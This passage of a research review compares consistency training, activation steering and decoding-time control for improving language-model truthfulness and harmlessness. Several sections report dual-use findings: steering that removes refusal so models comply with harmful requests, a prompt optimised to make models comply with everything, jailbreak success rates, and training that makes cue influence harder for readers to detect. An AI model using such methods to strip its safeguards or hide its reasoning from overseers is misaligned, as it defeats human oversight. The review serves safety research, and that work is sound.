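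Han and colleagues' own version reduced this damage. In it, the model replies to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy given the clean prompt scores each token of the reply. This training removed 76–85% of the cue's effect and 97–100% of the jailbreaks, so the gap between the targets narrowed but didn't close.

The rule for choosing models probably exaggerated BCT's advantage over ACT. Irpan and colleagues selected each method's learning rate by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. For Gemini, this led them to a BCT run that was much safer but much less helpful, although other BCT runs changed both less. The 5.7% and 38.1% attack success rates therefore compare models at different levels of helpfulness. The rule can't explain the whole difference, because ACT had little success reducing Gemini's jailbreaks at any learning rate they tried.

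### A follow-up with the opposite pattern

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on five open models and found nearly the reverse. ACT removed 96% of the cue's influence on held-out sycophancy questions, while BCT removed 22%. On ClearHarm, the average attack success rate was 35% before training and 36% after BCT. A new method, AttCT, which matches the model's attention patterns (how much it draws on each earlier token), removed 98% of the sycophancy effect but lowered ClearHarm attack success only to 27%.

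The jailbreak test may explain part of the reversal. One of its three sets is named after "vanilla" harmful requests, which have no wrapper. If the test prompts were mostly plain, consistency training could not help much, because it copies the model's existing response to plain requests. The paper lists jailbreak scores for ACT, but the caption of its detailed results says that ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks, so those scores are unreliable.

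The success against sycophancy was also narrow. On a different sycophancy benchmark, where 50% means no sycophancy, ACT reduced the average score only from 90% to 80%. So a model can learn to ignore suggested answers in multiple-choice questions and still be sycophantic elsewhere. However, training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreak data alone removed 58% of the cue's influence on sycophancy questions, even though it didn't reduce ClearHarm attack success.

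### Whether BCT and ACT change the model differently

Irpan and colleagues tracked the BCT and ACT losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. This is good evidence that the two methods change the model differently. Gautam and colleagues also found a difference when they compared the average shift in activations that each method caused. ACT and two related methods shifted activations in similar directions, but BCT's direction was nearly unrelated to theirs in the middle layers.

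Training methods that change a model in different ways can still have similar effects. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models with BCT, ACT and two other methods on the same sycophancy data. A few attention heads, which are parts of the network, carry the cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that remained after training with any of the methods. Training had apparently weakened the cue's influence without removing its route to the answer, much as DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text.

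The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. All the training cues came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work on cues at the end as well, although on one model this halved its effect on cues at the start.

### False beliefs, correct suggestions and hidden influence

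Consistency training can't correct a false belief. If a model says that coughing can stop a heart attack when asked plainly, training will teach it to repeat that answer when a user objects. The model's answer to the plain question works like the neutral answers in the MASK benchmark, so the method trains something close to honesty under pressure. It improves factual accuracy only when that answer is right. Harmlessness training also depends on how the model responds to the plain request, which is why the DeepMind researchers kept only harmful requests that the model already refused.

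Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already flawed. They first fine-tuned models to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, although BCT reduced it in 7 of 20 runs. In models fine-tuned on harmful material such as risky financial advice, both methods reduced broadly harmful behaviour by about 17 points.

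Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to answers to clean prompts that were already sycophantic, unlike those in the DeepMind study. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for a calculation and contains no user opinion to agree with.

Ignoring the added text also suits jailbreaks better than factual questions, because a user's suggestion is sometimes correct. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. After training, correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Adjusting BCT's targets to reflect whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training's overall effect. Harmlessness training has a similar problem when the added text makes a request legitimate, and a test containing only malicious prompts would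 not reveal it.

BCT can also hide a cue's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a cue still changed the answer, models mentioned it in their reasoning less often after training. This happened because BCT had trained them to reproduce reasoning written without the cue. Cues changed fewer answers overall, but the remaining failures were harder for a reader to notice.

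Their alternative bases the reward only on how often the model picks the suggested answer, so it doesn't penalize mentioning the cue. If the model picks that answer in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it, each cued sample that picks it gets a reward of $-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40)=-0.21$, and each one that doesn't gets $+0.14$. The method reduced cue-following on unfamiliar cues at least as much as BCT and largely preserved mentions of the cue. It required 256 sampled replies per question but worked with 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000.

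## Steering internal activations

Activation consistency training changes a model's weights to produce the activations the developer wants. Activation steering instead edits the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It often needs only a few hundred examples, and the developer can turn the edit off.

Steering also helps to show whether a model's answers improve because it has gained new knowledge or because it is making better use of what it already knew. Most methods add the same vector whatever the user asks, and one vector can't contain the answers to questions about both Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace and the Panama Canal. If the model answers more accurately with the vector added, it must already have been able to produce the better answers.

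### Computing and applying a direction

With contrastive pairs, the difference of means is the average gap between $h_i^+$, the activations at one layer for the response with the wanted property, and $h_i^-$, those for the response without it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computes it for seven behaviours that include refusal, hallucination and sycophancy:

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right)$$

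An alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) orient theirs to point from dishonest responses toward honest ones.

The researcher can then add the direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, or remove it:

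$$\text{add: } h'=h+\alpha d\qquad\qquad \text{remove: } h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,\qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two civil replies give (5, 3) and (4, 7), and the insulting replies paired with them give (1, 1) and (2, 1). The differences are (4, 2) and (2, 6). Their mean $d$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat d$ is (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component of the differences, computed without subtracting their mean, is similar, at about (0.53, 0.85).

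While the model writes a new reply, its activation is (2, 1). The component along $\hat d$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding $d$ once moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the component to 7. Removing the direction instead moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6), where the component is 0.

Adding a fixed vector also moves activations that needed no change. The civil activation (4, 7) already has a component of 8, and adding $d$ pushes it to 13. To avoid this, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, edit an activation only if its component falls below a threshold $m$:

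$$h'=h+(s-h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d\ \ \text{if } h\cdot\hat d<m,\qquad h'=h\ \ \text{otherwise}$$

If $m$ is 4.2, halfway between the two groups' averages, and the target $s$ is 6.7, the average for civil replies, then this method, which they call StTP, raises the component of (2, 1) from 2 to 6.7 and leaves (4, 7) unchanged. A variant called StMP instead reflects the component across the threshold, which at its basic strength would raise it from 2 to 6.4.

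The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that as the strength rises, a behaviour typically becomes more pronounced, peaks and then fades, while the text becomes steadily less coherent. Strengths that work on one set of questions may also fail on another. Raj chose strengths that should have lowered scores on each of three capability tests by no more than one percentage point, then checked them on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the strengths still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points.

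### Removing refusal and reducing hallucination

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods on three main models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Method | Direction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Remove it throughout the network |
| ACE | Difference of means | Replace the component with its average in the negative examples |
| CAA | Difference of means, from multiple-choice pairs | Add it at one layer, after the instruction |
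| PCA | Principal component | Add it at one layer |
| LAT | Principal component of differences between random pairs | Add it at several layers |

The benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas of safety-related behaviour. Siu and colleagues steered refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and used the other areas to look for side effects.

Steering worked best at removing refusal. Success on this task means complying with harmful requests, so closing the headroom makes a model more harmful. DIM and ACE closed more than half of the headroom on Llama and Qwen, raising compliance from under 5% of requests to more than half, but they did not close that much on Gemma.

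Results on hallucination were weaker and less consistent. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, which tested hallucination about world knowledge, steering hardly helped Gemma or the Qwen models, but CAA and PCA improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 50% over its starting level. Both methods add a direction, whereas the two that worked on refusal remove one. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal has a sharp boundary that a single direction can capture, while hallucination isn't a single property. They say their data can't confirm this.

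The comparison removes a safety behaviour in one case and tries to add accuracy in the other, so it doesn't show that harmlessness is easier to improve than truthfulness. Breaking refusal requires disrupting only one of the steps that produce it. Siu and colleagues left out the edit that would strengthen refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. The models also had less than five percentage points left to gain.

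The benchmark's explicit bias test, which measures whether a model agrees with toxic statements about particular groups, is its closest test of improving harmlessness. Even when steering against bias worked, it achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. That is no better than many of the hallucination results, although the models' high starting scores on bias may have left only the hardest cases to fix.

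The other kind of hallucination concerns a passage in the prompt. In one test, the passage contradicts itself and the model has to point this out. DIM cut hallucinations on that test by 54.5% in Gemma-2-2B when a filter limited the edit to relevant prompts, yet the same model could hardly be steered on world knowledge. Detecting a contradiction requires no outside facts, which may be why it was easier to improve. In another test in the same group, the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model must answer from the passage. A higher score on that test means the model follows the passage more closely, which can come with less accurate statements about the world.

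### Using one method to improve both targets

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, offer a fairer comparison, because they tried to improve both targets. Their method, Linear-AcT, is unrelated to activation consistency training. It handles each number in the activations separately, sorting the values from unwanted and wanted examples and fitting a line from one set to the other:

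$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta,\qquad a'=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,T(a)$$

If insulting examples give activation values of 1, 2 and 3 and civil ones give 3, 5 and 7, the line that maps the first set to the second is $T(a)=2a+1$. The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full shift). When the slope $\omega$ is 1, the map only adds the difference of means, so CAA and several other methods are special cases of it. Linear-AcT worked well on both targets at $\lambda=1$, which avoids a common source of unfairness in which the strength is tuned more carefully for one target than for the other.

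On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Linear-AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% on Llama 3 8B. It also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama. Truthfulness improved by more percentage points, but toxicity improved more relative to how much it could have improved. Toxic continuations fell by 87% on Gemma and 77% on Llama, while the gap to perfect TruthfulQA accuracy shrank by 6% and 10%, respectively.

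Two studies from 2026 also tested both truthfulness and harmlessness. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, borrowed a technique from control engineering. At every layer, their method (A-LQR) measures the activation's component along the desired direction, compares it with a target value, and corrects the difference. It uses a linear approximation of the network to predict how each correction will affect later layers.

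*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBRAS, a method that moves each activation toward wanted examples and away from unwanted ones, giving more weight to nearby examples. It also weakens the edit when a prompt looks unlike the examples.

Both studies scored TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, whereas the Linear-AcT figures come from multiple choice. These are the shares of headroom closed:

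| Method | Model | Toxicity | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 6% |
| Linear-AcT | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 10% |
| A-LQR | Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 37% |
| A-LQR | Llama 3 8B | 98% | 32% |
| A-LQR | Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 49% |
| A-LQR | Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 66% |
| COBRAS | Falcon 7B | 46% | 16% |
| COBRAS | Mistral 7B | 54% | 47% |
| COBRAS | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 44% |
| COBRAS | Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 14% |

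Toxicity improved more than truthfulness in every row, but the gap ranges from 7 to 81 percentage points. In the A-LQR results for Qwen, the gap is smaller for the larger model, which gained more on TruthfulQA than the smaller one did.

The pattern is weaker across the older methods that Dalili and colleagues tested. They ran eight methods, including COBRAS, on four models, and toxicity improved more than TruthfulQA in 20 of the 32 combinations. CAA on Mistral achieved 19% of the possible improvement in toxicity and 42% of the possible improvement on TruthfulQA. Linear-AcT on Llama 3.1 8B achieved 9% for toxicity and 14% for TruthfulQA, the opposite order from the original result on Llama 3 8B.

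Differences in measurement or set-up probably explain much of that reversal. When Skifstad and colleagues reran Linear-AcT on Llama 3 8B, it closed 80% of the toxicity headroom, similar to the 77% in Rodríguez and colleagues' original study. Both studies counted continuations that a classifier called toxic, while Dalili and colleagues used scores from Perspective. If those scores are averages, even perfect steering could not bring them to zero, because civil text usually scores slightly above zero. A modest gap in one study is therefore weak grounds for choosing one target over another.

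Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for the scores they reported, which probably inflates gains on both targets. In their table, Linear-AcT and another method each have identical truthfulness scores on Gemma and Llama, so the table contains at least one copying error. The A-LQR rows used above don't show this problem.

In the COBRAS study, some of the truthfulness gains came with less informative answers. On Mistral, truthful answers rose from 41.7% to 85.2% while informative ones fell from 94.8% to 80.3%. Toxicity scores can also improve while the text gets worse. CAA reduced Falcon's toxicity to 0.076, well below COBRAS's 0.138, but another measure suggested that the text had become far less natural.

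### Dispositions and specific knowledge

The targets discussed so far differ in many ways at once. Bas and Novak looked for a pattern across a wider range, computing directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100, and they compared steering with simply telling the model what to be:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
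|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Fabrication was among the easiest behaviours to induce. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above what prompting achieved. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't add knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

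The point about knowledge needs qualifying. The same model scored 89.1 when a prompt named the public figure, so it had enough information to imitate that person. The experiment shows that adding a direction is a poor way to call up specific knowledge. Steering also did badly at making the model write in capital letters, which requires no knowledge of anyone. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting, so incoherent text may explain part of the low scores. Bas and Novak edited only one layer, and another might have worked better for the public figures.

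The hallucination result also covers only steering toward fabrication. A model can fabricate by inventing any detail, so the ease of inducing fabrication is weak evidence of how easily steering could make the model accurate. The same is true of refusal in SteeringSafety, where an edit can break refusal but no opposite edit is equally useful. Both truthfulness and harmlessness seem easy to damage by steering, which is a reason not to infer how easily steering can add a behaviour from how easily it can remove one.

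### Steering toward honesty

Honesty under pressure is closer to a disposition than factual accuracy is, since a model that lies on the MASK benchmark gives a different answer when asked neutrally. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP, 75.5% with StMP, and 77.1% with a fixed added vector. Steering raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

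The training examples isolated willingness to tell the truth unusually well. In each of 50 scenarios, the system prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest versions differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Both versions gave the model the relevant fact, so the direction mostly had to capture whether the model would disclose it.

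Smaller models gained less in an earlier study by Góral and colleagues, who spread their edit over many layers, with its strength following a bell curve that peaks near the middle of the network. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's MASK score from 20.8% to 38.0%, closing 22% of the gap to a perfect score. Editing a single layer lowered two Qwen models' scores, from 27.0% to 24.4% and from 23.4% to 20.9%, while the spread-out edit raised both. On Mistral-7B, however, the single-layer edit did better, reaching 40.7% compared with 32.9% for the spread-out edit.

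The two sets of MASK scores probably aren't comparable. The original benchmark found that larger models tended to be less honest, yet here the 70-billion-parameter Llama starts with a much higher score than the 8-billion one. The studies may have treated evasive answers differently. If Herbster and colleagues followed the benchmark's usual rule, which doesn't count evasions as lies, some of their gain could also come from evasions.

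Herbster and colleagues also steered the same two models against toxicity, which makes theirs the closest comparison of honesty and harmlessness here. For each target, they used a system prompt that told the model to misbehave, either by hiding its mistake or by insulting people, and then tried to undo the effect by steering. The table shows how much of the gap steering recovered between the model's score under that prompt and its score under a good one:

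| Method | Llama, honesty | Llama, toxicity | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 74% | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| StTP | 77% | 91% | 56% | 101% |
| StMP | 55% | 85% | 37% | 102% |

Steering recovered more civility than honesty in all six comparisons. The starting scores were similar (24 for honesty and 20 for civility on Llama, 31 and 21 on Qwen), so a difference in room for improvement can't explain this. The fixed vector's success against toxicity on Llama is doubtful. In a separate test on ordinary instructions, which used the same strength but edited layer 29 instead of layer 26, a judge preferred the steered model's replies to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. StTP and StMP did not have this problem.

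Hidden beliefs also can't explain why honesty was harder to restore than civility. The system prompt states what the model did, and the judge that scored the replies also received the truth, so a reader could label honesty from the text alone. The gap may instead come from the scoring, since a reply had to disclose everything to get full marks for honesty but only had to avoid insults to count as civil. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that honesty can be the harder target even when it is easy to label.

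Part of the honesty gain may come from weakening the instruction to lie. When Herbster and colleagues edited activations only on the tokens Llama wrote, and not on the prompt, the StTP honesty score fell from 77 to 42, not far above the unsteered 24. When they steered the model to be compassionate under a prompt that told it to be dismissive, a similar restriction lowered the score less, from 75 to 62. They suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the instruction before the model starts to write. That would still make the model more honest in practice, but it is closer to ignoring an instruction than to becoming generally honest.

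### Whether steering can supply a missing fact

Steering seems to improve a model's honesty, meaning how well its statements match its beliefs, more readily than its knowledge. On MASK, Llama-3.3-70B gained most where it already had the relevant knowledge or the prompt supplied it. StTP raised its honesty by almost 28 points but cut its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%. On Qwen3.6-27B, honesty rose by 15 points while the MMLU score changed by less than a point.

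Steering Qwen2.5 32B for factual accuracy with A-LQR raised its combined TruthfulQA score from 55.3% to 84.7% but lowered its MMLU score from 82.8% to 75.4%. When the same method targeted toxicity, MMLU scores hardly changed. TruthfulQA tests models on popular misconceptions, so a model can score higher by rejecting popular claims more often, even if its factual knowledge hasn't improved.

Dalili and colleagues computed truthfulness directions from TruthfulQA and tested them on two sets of ordinary factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several methods lowered accuracy, most clearly on Natural Questions. COBRAS largely avoided the loss, but it weakens the edit on unfamiliar prompts, so it may have barely changed the model's activations on these questions.

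The main result on the other side is the 50% improvement on Wikipedia questions in Llama-3.1-8B. A single added vector can't have contained the answers, so the model must have recalled facts it wasn't using or avoided questions it would have got wrong. Factuality tuning with DPO similarly led models to use knowledge they already had. Researchers could test this directly by asking the model each question many times without steering, to separate the questions it sometimes gets right from those it never does. If steering only helps the model use existing knowledge, accuracy should rise on the first group and stay the same on the second.

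## Control at decoding time

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations, while decoding-time control changes only its next-token probabilities. A developer can therefore use decoding-time control on someone else's model if the provider reveals those probabilities. The guidance often comes from a second, smaller model, which can contribute facts as well as behavioral tendencies, unlike a single steering vector.

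### The expert and anti-expert formula

At each step, a language model gives every token a raw score $z$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method runs three models on the same text: the base model, an expert that shows the wanted behaviour ($z^+$) and an anti-expert that shows the unwanted behaviour ($z^-$). It combines their scores as follows:

$$\tilde P=\text{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big)\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \tilde P\propto P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

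The second form multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. The strength $\alpha$ controls how much the ratio changes the base model's probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and $\alpha=1$. In one case the text so far is "My neighbour is a" and the unwanted word is "moron". In the other the text is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", the unwanted word is "1951", and the correct word is "1955".

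| Insult case | Date case | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gardener | 1957 (wrong) | 40% | 45% | 20% | 0.900 | 63.5% |
| teacher | 1955 (right) | 20% | 45% | 20% | 0.450 | 31.8% |
| moron | 1951 (wrong) | 40% | 10% | 60% | 0.067 | 4.7% |

The probability of the unwanted word falls from 40% to 4.7% in both cases. That leaves a 95% chance of a civil word, but only a 32% chance of the correct year, 1955, because most of the probability that 1951 lost goes to 1957, which is also wrong. The two small models assign similar probabilities to 1955 and 1957, so the base model's preference for 1957 remains.

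Even the modest gain in the date case assumes that the expert gives 1951, the wrong year, a lower probability than the anti-expert does. An anti-expert trained on many insults will favour "moron" after almost any opening, but one trained on false statements about other musicians has no particular tendency to favour 1951 for Ma. If the anti-expert gives each of the three years the same probability as the expert does, every ratio is 1 and the formula changes nothing.

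### DExperts and toxicity

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *DEXPERTS* and used it mainly to reduce toxicity. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic. With $\alpha=2$, they used the pair to control GPT-2 Large on 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, which closes 75% of the gap to zero.

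The contrast between the civil expert and the toxic anti-expert mattered more than the expert itself. When the expert generated the continuations alone, the figure was still 46.4%. Using only the anti-expert lowered it to 19.1% but made the text much less natural. The anti-expert had learned the style of online comments as well as the insults, and without the civil expert to cancel the shared style, the formula subtracted both. Subtracting an anti-expert in the weights causes the same problem.

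The method worked with little data and small models. A pair trained on about 650 comments each, in roughly three minutes, reduced toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method. A pair built from the smallest GPT-2 did slightly better than the large pair. The large pair also worked on a version of GPT-3, lowering the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. These results fit the prediction that models learn surface-form targets from few examples, but the study includes no comparable experiment on truthfulness.

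Human raters saw a smaller difference than the Perspective classifier did. They rated the controlled text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they rated it more toxic. The openings were harmless, so many of the pairs the raters compared may have contained nothing toxic.

### Proxy-tuning on both targets

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the same formula to both targets at once. Their expert was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained to be a helpful and safe assistant, and their anti-expert was the untuned Llama 2 7B. They used the difference between expert and anti-expert to control the untuned 13B and 70B models, with $\alpha=1$ throughout. In the table, all results are percentages, and "chat" means the model of that size that Meta tuned directly.

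| Model | Toxic (ToxiGen) | True (TruthfulQA) | True and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat (the expert) | 0.0 | not reported | 81.3 | 55.9 |
| 13B untuned | 70.4 | 56.9 | 49.1 | 38.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 0.1 | 90.5 | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| 13B chat | 0.0 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 61.6 |
| 70B untuned | 67.4 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 42.3 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 0.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| 70B chat | 0.0 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 68.3 |

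Proxy-tuning achieved nearly all of the possible reduction in toxicity. It also achieved 78% of the possible improvement in truthful answers at 13B and 81% at 70B, and its rates of truthful answers were 3.2 and 6.5 points higher than the chat models', respectively. This is good evidence against the simple claim that truthfulness hardly responds to methods that work on toxicity. One pair of small models greatly improved both, at a strength that nobody had tuned for either.

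Toxicity still improved more, even though the set-up favoured truthfulness. On TruthfulQA only, the expert, but not the base model or the anti-expert, received a system prompt telling it not to share false information if it didn't know the answer. Some of the gain over the untuned models may therefore come from this prompt. The larger chat models received the same prompt, so it doesn't explain why proxy-tuning beat them.

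### Preserved knowledge or borrowed caution

Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that decoding-time control may preserve knowledge that changing the weights can damage. Alternatively, the small chat model may pass on a cautious style, such as a habit of challenging popular claims, which can raise TruthfulQA scores without any extra knowledge.

Proxy-tuned models picked the right multiple-choice answer less often than the chat models, by 4.2 points at 13B and 9.1 at 70B. This counts against the first explanation, since they should have done better if proxy-tuning preserved more knowledge. Nearly every reply was in a valid format, so formatting doesn't explain the shortfall.

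The result was similar on trivia questions, where caution doesn't raise the score. The 70B model scored 62.7% when proxy-tuned with a 7B expert trained on TriviaQA, 63.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 75.3% with LoRA fine-tuning. The large model probably had a lot of knowledge that proxy-tuning didn't bring out.

Proxy-tuning also seems to have changed the model's style. Among the ten words whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA, "There" typically began "There is no scientific", "common" appeared in "is a common myth", and "provide" in "I cannot provide". As the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0, truthful answers kept increasing, but informative ones peaked at 0.4. Stronger control seems to have made the model decline to answer more often.

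Declining to answer can't explain most of the advantage over the chat models, though. At 70B, the proxy-tuned model's share of truthful answers was 6.5 points higher than the chat model's, while its share of informative answers was only 1.0 point lower. Much of the difference must come from answers that assert something, such as that a belief is a myth. The 7B expert also scored higher than both larger chat models on answers that were both true and informative, so much of the proxy-tuned models' lead may come from the expert.

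The combined model does use some of the large base model's knowledge. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) applied the same arithmetic to three model families, with GPT-4 judging factual accuracy. Combining a small chat model with a large base model achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain from switching to a large chat model. But the large chat model was still more accurate than the combination. If direct tuning destroyed knowledge that the combination kept, one would expect the reverse. Caution borrowed from the small tuned model therefore seems to be the better explanation for most of proxy-tuning's lead on TruthfulQA.

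Training models to be cautious can lower their factual accuracy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals (2026)* reports that models became substantially less accurate when they were trained first to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Training in the reverse order preserved their accuracy.

An expert can also supply facts that the base model lacks. Liu, Han and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles about recent events, then used it to control GPT-3.5. Accuracy on a set of questions about recent events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small gain given that they had retrieved the articles for those questions.

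### Contrastive decoding for hallucination

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines contrastive decoding with the formula $\text{softmax}\big(z^++\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big)$. The method usually needs no separate expert, because the model that writes the text can supply $z^+$. Often $z^-$ comes from the same model under worse conditions, and methods differ mainly in how they worsen those conditions.

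Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a passage in the prompt, and favours the words that the passage made more likely. This helps when the model would otherwise ignore the passage. But Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if the passage contains a wrong date, that date may gain the most probability.

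Induce-then-contrast decoding comes closest to an anti-expert for falsehood. A developer fine-tunes or prompts a copy of the model to hallucinate, then subtracts the copy's scores from the original model's. *DHI (2026)* presents a variant that trains the copy on factual data with an altered loss, so nobody has to write false examples. Huang notes that such a copy may lose ordinary language skills as well as accuracy, which would make the contrast less specific to falsehood.

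DoLa, a third method, subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from those of the final layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late in the network. On LLaMA-33B, it raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. According to Huang's breakdown, truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4% while informative ones rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, so the gain came mostly from the model answering more often.

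DoLa's gains also depend on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models using TruthfulQA questions with one correct option. Accuracy rose on two (Llama 1 7B and Pythia), stayed the same on five and fell on three. The paper also found that the original study had skipped a normalisation step in its scoring. On questions with several correct options, fixing this cut Llama 1's improvement from 23 points to 11.

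Other results are mixed. *Integrative Decoding (2024)* reports that DoLa lowered Llama 2's share of truthful answers from 50.7% to 49.5%. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that Gemma-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 31.5% to 36.8%, but also that contrastive methods lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on another factuality test.

### Contrastive decoding for safety

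For harmlessness, developers can contrast two prompts. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) optimised one system prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply with everything, then subtracted the token scores under the second prompt from those under the first. The optimisation took less than three minutes per model. Across seven models, the average share of harmless responses to one set of dangerous questions rose from 60.9% with an ordinary safety prompt to 96.1%, closing 90% of the gap to 100%. On a set of malicious instructions, it rose from 77.0% to 91.6%, closing 63% of the gap.

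The hostile prompt may matter less than it seems. In a simpler version without optimisation, subtracting the scores under a hand-written harmful prompt gave 88.4% harmless responses to the dangerous questions, and subtracting those under an empty prompt gave 86.7%. Much of the benefit may come from amplifying the safety prompt, which needs no example of misbehaviour.

A developer can also adjust the balance between targets while the model runs. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then changed how much each contributed to the next-token scores. This produced a smooth trade-off without further training.

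### The critique from image models

Much of the research on contrastive decoding concerns models that describe images, where hallucination means mentioning an object that isn't there. The degraded version is often the same model given a noisy copy of the image. Two studies conclude that the reported gains have little to do with hallucination.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, looked at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a chair. On a test where the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "no" too often, contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a test where it already answered "yes" too often, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced comparable gains.

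Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question, which uses no information about any image, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the best of three contrastive methods. Probes on LLaVA's activations could detect whether the object was present even with the degraded input, so subtraction largely cancelled that information.

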